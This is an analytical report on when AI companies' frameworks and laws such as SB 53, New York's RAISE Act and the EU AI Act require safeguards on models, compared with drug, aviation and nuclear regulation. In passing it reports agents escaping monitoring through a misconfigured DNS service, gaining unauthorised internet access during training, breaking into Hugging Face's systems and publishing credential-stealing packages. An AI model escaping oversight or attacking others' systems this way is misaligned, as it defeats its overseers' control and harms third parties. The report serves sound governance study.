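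OpenAI's requirement for safeguards may not have been very firm to begin with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, praised its attention to misaligned models in internal use but criticized the sections on safeguards for generally setting no level of assurance, which leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide what counts as enough.

### What OpenAI does before staff get a model

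OpenAI's practice now goes well beyond the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it enters the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

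In the research stage, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors everything they generate. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

Stopping an agent can also take longer than planned. During the September escape, an agent used a misconfigured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's limit for unresolved severe alerts was 30 minutes.

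Internal deployment begins when staff can use the model outside the isolated environment, for example through an employee version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. OpenAI requires several things first:

- Alignment tests, some of which look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff working with Codex to see how the new model would have behaved.
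- Tests of how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't.
- Classifiers against hacking misuse and help with biological weapons, in the same configuration as for the public.

Staff who use Codex must generally also use a reviewer program that sends risky-looking actions back to them before the actions run.

This is probably the closest any developer has come to the end-of-training rule. Public-grade misuse filters apply to staff from the first day of ordinary use, which is more than the staged version of the rule would require. However, the trigger is the model's exit from isolation. Researchers can keep a finished model in the research stage indefinitely and do a great deal with it there. OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents that it set to work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem.

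The November document also describes current practice, which OpenAI can change more easily than a formal framework. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI treats safety cases for training as an aspiration for now and has published only early guidelines. If OpenAI made them binding, its main trigger for safeguards would come before the end of training for every frontier model, whatever the model's risk level.

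### Anthropic's move away from a training trigger

Anthropic's framework once required safeguards to be in place before a dangerous model existed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had to pause if it could not put those measures in place before reaching the next capability level.

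Anthropic removed that unilateral promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, commits it to delays only in situations that depend on its competitors. One is that Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that nobody else is close to having one. Another is that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic can't match them. Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

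The company can still choose to pause, as it did with pretraining in November. But a model reaching a dangerous capability level no longer sets a deadline for the company to have safeguards ready or stop work.

The rewrite also dropped a testing schedule tied to training. Anthropic had already loosened that schedule in October 2024, lengthening the interval from three months to six. It reported that it had once finished three days late, and that the shorter interval led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Any 90-day deadline for reassessment could cause the same problems, including the backstop that would make an end-of-training rule harder to evade. Such a deadline is much more workable if a short report can satisfy it.

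### Risk reports on internal models

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. The report covers an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those in an earlier report. At a minimum, that includes any internal model Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

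If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the risks are significantly greater, but the policy sets no deadline for that determination. If staff start using a model on 1 March and the company makes the determination on 20 April, the analysis is due on 20 May, 80 days after staff got the model. By then, the model could have done a lot of research, or the company could have released it.

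Anthropic's trigger for internal models does not cover chemical and biological weapons. A public model needs a new analysis if it is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed for weapons risks. An equally capable internal model needs one only if it also raises the risk of misalignment or automated research. This makes some sense because far fewer people can use an internal model, but it does not account for the danger that someone steals or leaks the weights.

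For models that could help amateurs make known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers and weight security. The current policy doesn't specify when in a model's life each protection must be in place. The October 2024 version was clearer about internal use. It required access controls and monitoring for models used internally, and heavy red-teaming for general release.

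The strictest recommendations on insiders apply at the threshold for automated AI research. A developer at that threshold should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them unilaterally.

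A company could also be close to that threshold without crossing it. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, measured against both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In July, Anthropic clarified that overall progress has to accelerate. If AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it equally, the threshold would not apply. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached it.

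### What Anthropic checks before internal use

Anthropic's written policy does not require the company to test a model before staff use it. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview went beyond the policy, and Anthropic seems to have kept the practice. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its "pre-internal-deployment review process". Under the policy, once a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic must either follow that description or report the change. The review therefore has some formal backing now, although Anthropic could drop it and explain later.

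The same report shows that the internal trigger can bring information about unreleased models to the public. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Staff were already making heavy use of Model 2, the stronger one, to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. If the framework had covered only released models, the public would probably not have learned any of this in August. However, the report disclosed the internal use only after it had begun.

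Some people who use a model, such as contractors, are neither customers nor ordinary staff. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) highlights a case from the August report in which Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, or roughly 400,000 a day, while its biological weapons classifiers were off. These figures are not evidence that any contractor tried to build a weapon, but they show that safeguards designed around public products can miss a very large group of users. A rule requiring safeguards once a model finishes training would at least make it clear that contractors' access counts, though a company could still forget to turn the classifiers on.

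### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company conducts a safety case review before external launch. In September 2025, it announced that it was extending these reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models that reach the levels for advanced AI research (Google DeepMind, 2025). Besides misuse, it was concerned about misalignment, because such models might act without anyone directing them and would probably be used in developing and deploying AI.

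A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would still get no review until launch. The term "large-scale" could also leave out a small team that gave a new model wide permissions, even though a few people running thousands of agents could do more with it than a whole department using it as a chatbot.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) followed in April. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers it an improvement overall. The new version raises the security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats and well-resourced non-state attackers, and it merges the categories for misalignment and AI research. The commentary's main criticism is that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This affects the timing of safeguards because the company decides when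 an internal deployment has become large.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, was unusual in restricting models before release. If a model reached the High risk level, Meta would not release it, would limit access to a core research team, and would protect it against theft. If a model reached Critical, Meta would stop development. On access and weight security, the framework was therefore fairly close to the end-of-training rule. xAI's framework of August 2025 used deployment as its trigger and set limits for deployed systems, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects. Either company may have changed its triggers since.

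### The Future of Life Institute survey

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked developers three questions about broad internal deployment. The table of answers it published has columns for OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Z.ai, but not for Meta.

Three companies answered a question about whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment. One finished the tests before and one after. The third had completed only its outside tests of hacking ability, scheming (pursuing hidden goals) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

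The question about required safety testing received the two opposite answers already mentioned, equal effort and no formal requirements. OpenAI instead referred to its rule for Critical models and said it had none at the time.

The last question listed possible safeguards. One company ticked misuse filters, one ticked keeping logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, and two ticked limits on helpful-only models. Another company said its safeguards depended on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use. No company ticked the two most demanding options, which were analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity and live monitoring that edits or replaces suspicious outputs.

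These answers are companies' descriptions of themselves, and they are now old. OpenAI cited a rule that applied to none of its models, but has since begun monitoring all internal use with tools. The answers are still a useful baseline because they suggest that most safeguards on internal use are recent and that companies adopted them in practice before writing them into frameworks.

### How far the frameworks would have to move

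OpenAI would need to change its framework the least to require safeguards at the end of training. It would have to extend its development safeguards from Critical to High, write the November practices into the framework, and stop treating isolation as a reason to leave a finished model in the research stage. Anthropic already has many of the protections, but its framework mostly requires it to report on internal models. It would need a safeguard requirement that applied before staff used a model and covered weapons as well as misalignment. Its 14-day wait wouldn't be enough, because it restricts only one use of a new model.

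Google DeepMind would need to review models with dangerous misuse abilities before internal use too, and drop the condition that the use be large-scale. For all of these companies, changing when the safeguards apply would be easier than changing who decides whether a model has reached the level that requires them. Each framework leaves that decision to the company.

| Company | During training | At internal use | Before release | Main change under an end-of-training rule |
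|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Framework: safeguards at Critical. Practice: isolation and monitoring of frontier models | Practice: alignment tests and public-grade misuse classifiers before staff use | Framework: safeguards at High and Critical | Extend the development requirement to High |
| Anthropic | No fixed trigger since February 2026 | Framework: analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk. Practice: a review before staff use | Framework: analysis of significantly more capable models | Require safeguards, not only reports, before staff use |
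| Google DeepMind | Framework: checks for capability levels throughout a model's life | Framework: safety case review for large-scale use at AI research levels | Framework: safety case review at relevant levels | Add misuse levels and smaller internal deployments |
| Meta (2025 version) | Framework: restricted access at High; development stops at Critical | Framework: core research team only at High | Framework: no release at High or Critical | Add misuse filters and monitoring for the research team |
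| xAI (2025 version) | Limits on dangerous answers not yet due | Limits not yet due | Framework: limits on dangerous answers | Apply the limits to finished models before staff use |

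## When the law's duties begin

A company can rewrite its safety framework at almost any time, but in California a large developer now has to follow whichever version it has published. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a very similar law, the European Union has a broader one, the AI Act, and members of Congress have proposed others. None of the three laws, nor the main federal proposal, makes the end of training a trigger. Their duties start earlier, when a company begins a large training run, or later, when staff or customers get the model.

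### California's SB 53

Some of SB 53's duties apply before a model finishes training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover security for unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

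The law requires the company to describe how it secures unreleased weights, but it lets the company choose the protections and sets no minimum standard. A framework that promises little is therefore easy to comply with, although the company has to publish it.

A model becomes a "frontier model" once its training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, has used more than $10^{26}$ operations. If pretraining takes $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations and reinforcement learning adds another $5 \times 10^{25}$, the model passes the threshold 60 percent of the way through reinforcement learning. Read literally, the law would treat a checkpoint from just before that point differently from one just after it.

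The best-known duty requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its risk assessments. The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, but excluded access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore give outside testers access without having to publish the report.

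The law is much vaguer about internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it, how deeply the company integrates it into other systems, or how far the company relies on the results. When a few researchers run thousands of agents, their use can be extensive by one of these measures but not by another.

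A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, so the summaries are confidential.

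The word "any" weakens this duty. The legal research group LawAI argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also covers California, that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing internal risks less thoroughly. The summaries still have an advantage over the transparency report because they can cover a model the company never releases. SB 53 also has no general exception for research, so a company can't avoid the summaries by using a model only in its laboratories.

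### Incidents before release

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, whether or not they have released the model. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

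The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI objects that a developer cannot judge this with confidence. It concludes that the law will often not cover an agent that escapes its sandbox and carries out a cyberattack, roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

California may lower its threshold for reporting safety incidents. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers losses of control. LawAI proposes that developers report stolen unreleased weights, autonomous cyberattacks and models evading controls when these occur, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training.

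That last change would also remove the computing threshold for incident reports. Public information doesn't show whether the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had used more than $10^{26}$ operations. As training methods improve, developers will probably build equally dangerous models with less computing, and a reporting duty tied to the threshold would not cover them.

### New York's RAISE Act

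New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law.

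The definitions of "deploy" and "critical safety incident" are the same, as are the undefined reference to extensive internal use and the summaries due every three months. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. A developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can also write rules to implement the law, so it could presumably define "extensively" without waiting for the legislature.

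New York's law has one duty that clearly begins before training. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence to train, but a company could meet the requirement without having any safeguards, because the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The statement doesn't have to mention any particular model, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

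The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, but it does not exempt a company's own research.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system combines a model with the software people need to use it. LawAI explains that lawmakers first wrote the Act for systems with specific purposes and added the section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The dispute over internal use comes from how these two parts interact.

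Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a company that places an AI system on the EU market or puts one "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing them on the market. On a literal reading, a company can finish a model and give it to its whole staff without owing any of the duties for general-purpose models.

Article 3(63) supports the literal reading because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory introduction, also states that the duties for models should apply once the models are on the market.

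Pistillo gives three arguments for covering internal models anyway. The most persuasive is that staff usually use a model through a coding agent rather than working with the bare weights. The company connects the model to the agent, gives it tools and permissions, and puts the system into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The duties for general-purpose models would then begin when staff get the coding agent, perhaps months before release.

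Another argument relies on a broad reading of "placing on the market". The Act defines this as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company that supplies a model to its own engineers arguably does so in the course of its business. The European Commission's guidelines also list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo doubts this reading because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

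The third argument is that if the Act covered internal systems except those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's weaker, specialised tools and leave out its most capable ones. It would be odd for lawmakers to want this, although they did give general-purpose models lighter duties in other respects.

Relying on Recital 97 is open to challenge because a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a reading of another recital that conflicts with the Act's research exception. Recital 97 is easier to defend because it explains what "placed on the market" means and doesn't contradict Article 2, but a court could still decide that it stretches that phrase too far.

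The other weakness is in the recital itself, which excludes a model used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. A model that only tidies up meeting notes might qualify, but that is much harder to argue for a model that writes a company's product code or helps train the next model it will sell. The exclusion therefore probably doesn't help the companies whose internal use raises the most concern.

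A US company that trained a model in Texas could also bring it within the Act if its engineers in Dublin used it. Under Article 2(1)(c), it may be enough for staff in the EU to use the system's output. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, argues that the Act could apply from the first use of that output in the EU. A company that kept both the model and its output in the United States would have a stronger case that its duties hadn't started.

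Pistillo's reading seems the better one for a coding agent that European staff use every day. But the question is still open, and a company deciding today whether to comply has a respectable argument for waiting until release.

### Research exceptions in the AI Act

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending at first deployment, inside or outside the company. The end of training falls within the exempt period, so it doesn't start any duty under this article. The Act doesn't specify which activities count as development, so the term could cover all of pretraining and post-training or only part of them.

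The distinction between testing and use therefore matters here too. The exemption would cover Anthropic's evaluation of the early Opus 4.6 snapshots but not its staff's ordinary engineering work with them.

The exemption in Article 2(6) also applies after deployment, but only to models or systems that a company has specifically developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a company intends to sell has another purpose, so it does not qualify. Recital 25 confirms that the law still covers other systems used for research, and it distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

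The Act does not define either kind of research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts improving production in a pilot plant as product research. In AI, training a model with a deliberate flaw to see whether an audit finds it would resemble scientific research, while improving a company's reinforcement-learning methods or getting more use out of its chips would resemble product research.

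The Large Hadron Collider is clearly scientific and also enormous, so a project's size doesn't determine whether it counts as scientific research. The EU's data protection regulation describes such research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. If a court adopted that description, AI companies could label much more of their work scientific, but they would still have to show that scientific research was its sole purpose.

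The phrase "AI systems or AI models" may also create a loophole. Suppose a company takes a general-purpose model that it uses for other work and builds it into a system meant solely for scientific research. The system might qualify for the exception even though the model doesn't. Pistillo leaves open whether it is enough for one of them to qualify. If it is, a company could put the same frontier model inside several systems and claim the exception for some of them.

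### Duties that reach back into training

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess and reduce risks from models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before the model reaches the market. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission defined that lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pretraining run.

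Beyond requiring assessment, the Code allows a signatory to proceed with developing or using a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2, as quoted by Pistillo). This is stricter than the end-of-training rule in that it could stop a company in the middle of a training run, but looser in that each signatory defines "acceptable". Kwon and Casper warn that companies could describe their internal environments as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

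These early duties still depend on whether the Act covers the model. LawAI cites the view that a model headed for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement begins only at launch. If so, a company that neglects risks during development could face consequences after launch, but this gives little incentive to a company that plans to keep its best model internal. The Code also requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

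The Hugging Face incident shows that the reporting duty can depend on a model's release date. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The prototype behind most of the attack was not intended for release, and in LawAI's analysis it could not have triggered the reporting duty by itself. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began. Because Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, a useful report had to include the prototype too.

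Even then, it was uncertain whether the incident counted as serious. The Act's definition covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It seems to count only physical objects as property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts.

In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a package registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. LawAI suggests this may be partly because of uncertainty about the scope of the duty.

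### Federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, has two trigger points. Kwon and Casper explain that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. This duty could cover a model used only inside a company, if internal research counts as use "in interstate or foreign commerce".

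The bill's ban on deploying a model that hasn't complied would start much later. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that ignored the evaluation programme but kept its model in-house would break the first requirement but not the ban. Regulators would also have to know about the company before they could request anything from it.

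SB 53, the RAISE Act and Rep. Trahan's Frontier Act all count storage among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk, but their definitions of that risk don't specify when a company's safeguards are due. Amodei's outline for legislation, which is not a bill, does specify when assessments would be due.

A federal law could also move the trigger later. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state rules with duties that began only when a model left the developer's custody, developers would no longer have to send summaries about internal use to California.

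### SB 1047, the vetoed alternative

California came close to having a much earlier trigger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut everything down, including the training run and any copies of the model under their control.

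The next duties began before a developer used the model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, or to legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep detailed test records and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use the model.

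The exception covered only training and evaluation of the same model. An engineer who used a finished model to fix product code or to generate training data for its successor would have triggered the duties. That is a much clearer standard than "extensively". The exception also allowed safety tests before the safeguards were ready, although a company could still have argued over what made an evaluation reasonable.

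SB 1047 also defined a reportable incident more broadly. A theft or escape of weights counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, and the developer had 72 hours to report it. Fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training. Since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum for a first such violation was always above $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

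A year after the veto, California passed a law that kept the idea of a written safety plan but dropped the ban on using an unreasonably dangerous model.

### One model from March to July

Suppose a large US developer with offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin trains a model from 1 to 31 March 2027. Staff in all three offices start using it through a coding agent on 15 April, and the company releases it worldwide on 15 July. The model is well above every computing threshold. The table also applies the federal bill and SB 1047 as if they were law.

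| Law or proposal | By 1 March | 31 March: training ends | 15 April: staff use begins | 15 July: release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published framework, including security for unreleased weights | Nothing new | Review under the framework if use is "extensive"; later summaries of any internal-risk assessments | Transparency report |
| RAISE Act | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Nothing new | The same | Transparency report |
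| AI Act, literal reading | Risk duties for a model headed for the market, enforceable later | Nothing new | Nothing new for the model | Model duties become enforceable |
| AI Act, Pistillo's reading | The same | Nothing new | Model counts as placed on the market | Model is already covered |
| Federal bill | Take part in evaluations and supply materials on request | Nothing new | Nothing new | No release unless the developer has complied |
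| SB 1047 | Cybersecurity, shutdown ability and safety protocol | Nothing new | Assessment and safeguards due; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Same standard applies to release |
| End-of-training rule | Nothing from the rule itself | Release safeguards due | Safeguards already in place | Safeguards already in place |

SB 1047's duties would have begun within 15 days of the date set by the end-of-training rule. Under SB 53, the first internal-use summary after staff get the model might not be due until 30 June, after they have used it for 76 days. The public would get the transparency report more than two weeks later.

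If the model broke out of a test environment in May and attacked another company's servers without hurting anyone, neither state law would clearly require a report. Under the AI Act, the company could argue that the model wasn't yet on the market, but the AI Office could answer that the Dublin engineers had been using it since April. SB 1047 would have required the company to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if the attack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

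If the company then cancelled the launch and kept the model for its own research, it would never have to publish a transparency report in either state. The federal ban would never apply, and on the literal reading of the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models wouldn't either. The company would still have to follow its published framework and summarise any internal-risk assessments it chose to make.

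## How drug, aviation and nuclear regulators choose the trigger

US regulators of new drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants all step in well before a company sells anything. Their practice is a precedent for applying AI safeguards before release, though not necessarily at the end of training.

### Drugs

A company can create a new molecule and test it on cells and laboratory animals before it needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the federal rule on experimental drugs, exempts drugs meant only for such tests if the company follows certain shipping rules. According to FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the agency's role begins when the company wants to try the molecule in people. The molecule's legal status changes at that point, even though the molecule itself has not changed.

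The company must file an application with animal data suggesting that the drug is reasonably safe to try in people, evidence that the company can make consistent batches, and a detailed plan for the trial. It must also commit to getting participants' informed consent and to letting an institutional review board examine the study. FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* describes these boards as panels of at least five experts and lay people who protect participants' rights and welfare.

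The company then waits 30 days while the FDA reviews the plan. The agency can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops a trial, if, for example, the risk to participants is unreasonable or the investigators aren't qualified. Holds are rare, according to FDA's *Step 3*. If the 30 days pass without a hold, the trial can begin even though the FDA hasn't declared the drug safe.

Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, investigators may not give a drug to human subjects until the investigational new drug application takes effect. An experiment counts as a clinical investigation even if it involves only one person. This threshold is much harder to dispute than "extensive" internal use, the phrase in the California and New York AI laws.

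Drug trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, whom researchers watch closely to learn about side effects and doses. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and tests whether the drug works. Phase 3 can involve several thousand, enough to reveal some of the rarer side effects. FDA estimates that about 70 percent of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33 percent from Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent from Phase 3, so about six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three. Testing in phases is a way to find the failures while few people are taking the drug.

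To sell the drug, the company must file a second application showing that the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Before approval, the company can charge for the drug only with the FDA's written permission, and generally only to recover its costs.

### Aircraft

A manufacturer that wants to test-fly a new kind of aircraft needs a special experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). As Stix and colleagues explain, the manufacturer must tell the FAA where it will fly, roughly how long the tests will take or how many flights they need, and anything else the FAA considers necessary to protect the public. The certificate covers only the stated purpose and area, and the aircraft may not fly over densely populated places. This restriction reduces the danger to people on the ground, who, unlike the test pilots, have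 not accepted the risk of an unproven design.

Flight tests provide much of the evidence for the next permission, the type certificate, which approves the design. To get it, the manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and flights that the design meets the FAA's safety standards. Before an aircraft built to that design can carry airline passengers, it needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is in a condition to fly safely.

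A manufacturer needs approval for any major change to an approved design. A single approval could cover every copy of a model's weights because the copies are identical, but a fine-tuned version would be a changed design.

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) steps in earliest. Under the rules Stix and colleagues described in 2025, a company needs a construction permit before it starts building a reactor. Its application must assess the risk to public health and show how the design meets minimum criteria. To run the reactor, the company needs an operating licence, and it submits a final safety analysis of the whole plant and a physical security plan to get one.

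A company can also apply for one licence that covers both construction and operation. It still can't load fuel until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets the criteria in the licence. At Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, the NRC made that finding in August 2022 and the operator loaded fuel in October. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in March 2023 and entered commercial operation at the end of July, nearly a year after the finding.

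The operator used those months for tests, first at very low power and then at higher levels. For some older plants, the NRC initially issued a licence limited to 5 percent of full power. An empty reactor can't have a nuclear accident, but once it is fuelled, even low-power operation makes the fuel and some of the reactor's parts more radioactive.

Reactors built only for testing go through largely the same process as commercial ones, so doing only research does not avoid the safety review. If a reactor does both research and commercial work, the class of licence depends on whether more than half of its annual cost goes to commercial activity. This test is crude, but an accountant can apply it. One exception in the EU's AI Act requires that an AI system's "sole purpose" be scientific research, which would be much harder to establish.

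### Where control starts

A company needs permission before it first gives a new drug to a person, first flies a new aircraft or loads fuel into a nuclear reactor. Each of these steps makes the product much more able to hurt people. The permission is narrow at first and widens as the company collects evidence, and sale or full operation comes last.

The regulators also see the product in its early stages, when people understand its risks least. Kwon and Casper point out that NRC inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must send the FDA trial plans and results before and during testing. Kwon and Casper argue that AI regulation mostly does the opposite.

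This is decent support for acting before release, but it is a problem for the end-of-training rule, because none of these regulators uses completion of the product as the trigger. A drug company can store a finished molecule for years without filing for a human trial, and a manufacturer can keep a finished aircraft in a hangar. The NRC's inspection of a finished plant comes closest, since it checks the completed object, as tests on a model's final weights would. But its deadline is the loading of fuel, so a company could finish a plant and leave it unfueled without reaching that deadline.

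### The AI version of a first dose

The first dose or flight corresponds more closely to the first time a model can affect something outside a test, such as the company's code or an employee's accounts, than to the model's first run. Weights do nothing until someone runs them, and a run in a sealed test environment is more like an animal experiment.

| Possible AI trigger | Closest older counterpart | Main difference |
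|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Permit to build a reactor | Engineers can predict a reactor's behaviour from its design much better than a model's |
| End of training | Inspection of a finished plant | The model may already have acted through tools |
| First run in a sealed environment | Animal tests, or ground tests of an aircraft | A model may look for a way out |
| First access to company systems | First human dose, first flight, loading of fuel | Access can begin before training ends |
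| Public release | Approval for sale, or passenger service | A company can profit greatly from a model without releasing it |

On this comparison, first internal use looks like a better trigger than the end of training, but a model can act while it is still being trained. A molecule does nothing while chemists are synthesising it, whereas a model in reinforcement learning may be running programs and using tools. In the middle of one training run, an OpenAI agent gained internet access that the company had not allowed, so the equivalent of its first flight came before training had ended.

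Exempting laboratory work is also riskier for AI than for drugs. The FDA can let companies test drugs on mice without a human-trial application because those tests rarely endanger anyone outside the laboratory. OpenAI's hacking tests were also supposed to be laboratory work, but the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. An AI regulator that copied the drug exemption would have to add conditions on containment. The aviation rule is a better model here because it keeps tests away from people who have not agreed to take part, in case a test goes wrong.

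A Phase 1 trial limits the harm a bad drug can do by limiting how many people take it. Limiting the number of users works less well for AI, because a few engineers can run thousands of agents.

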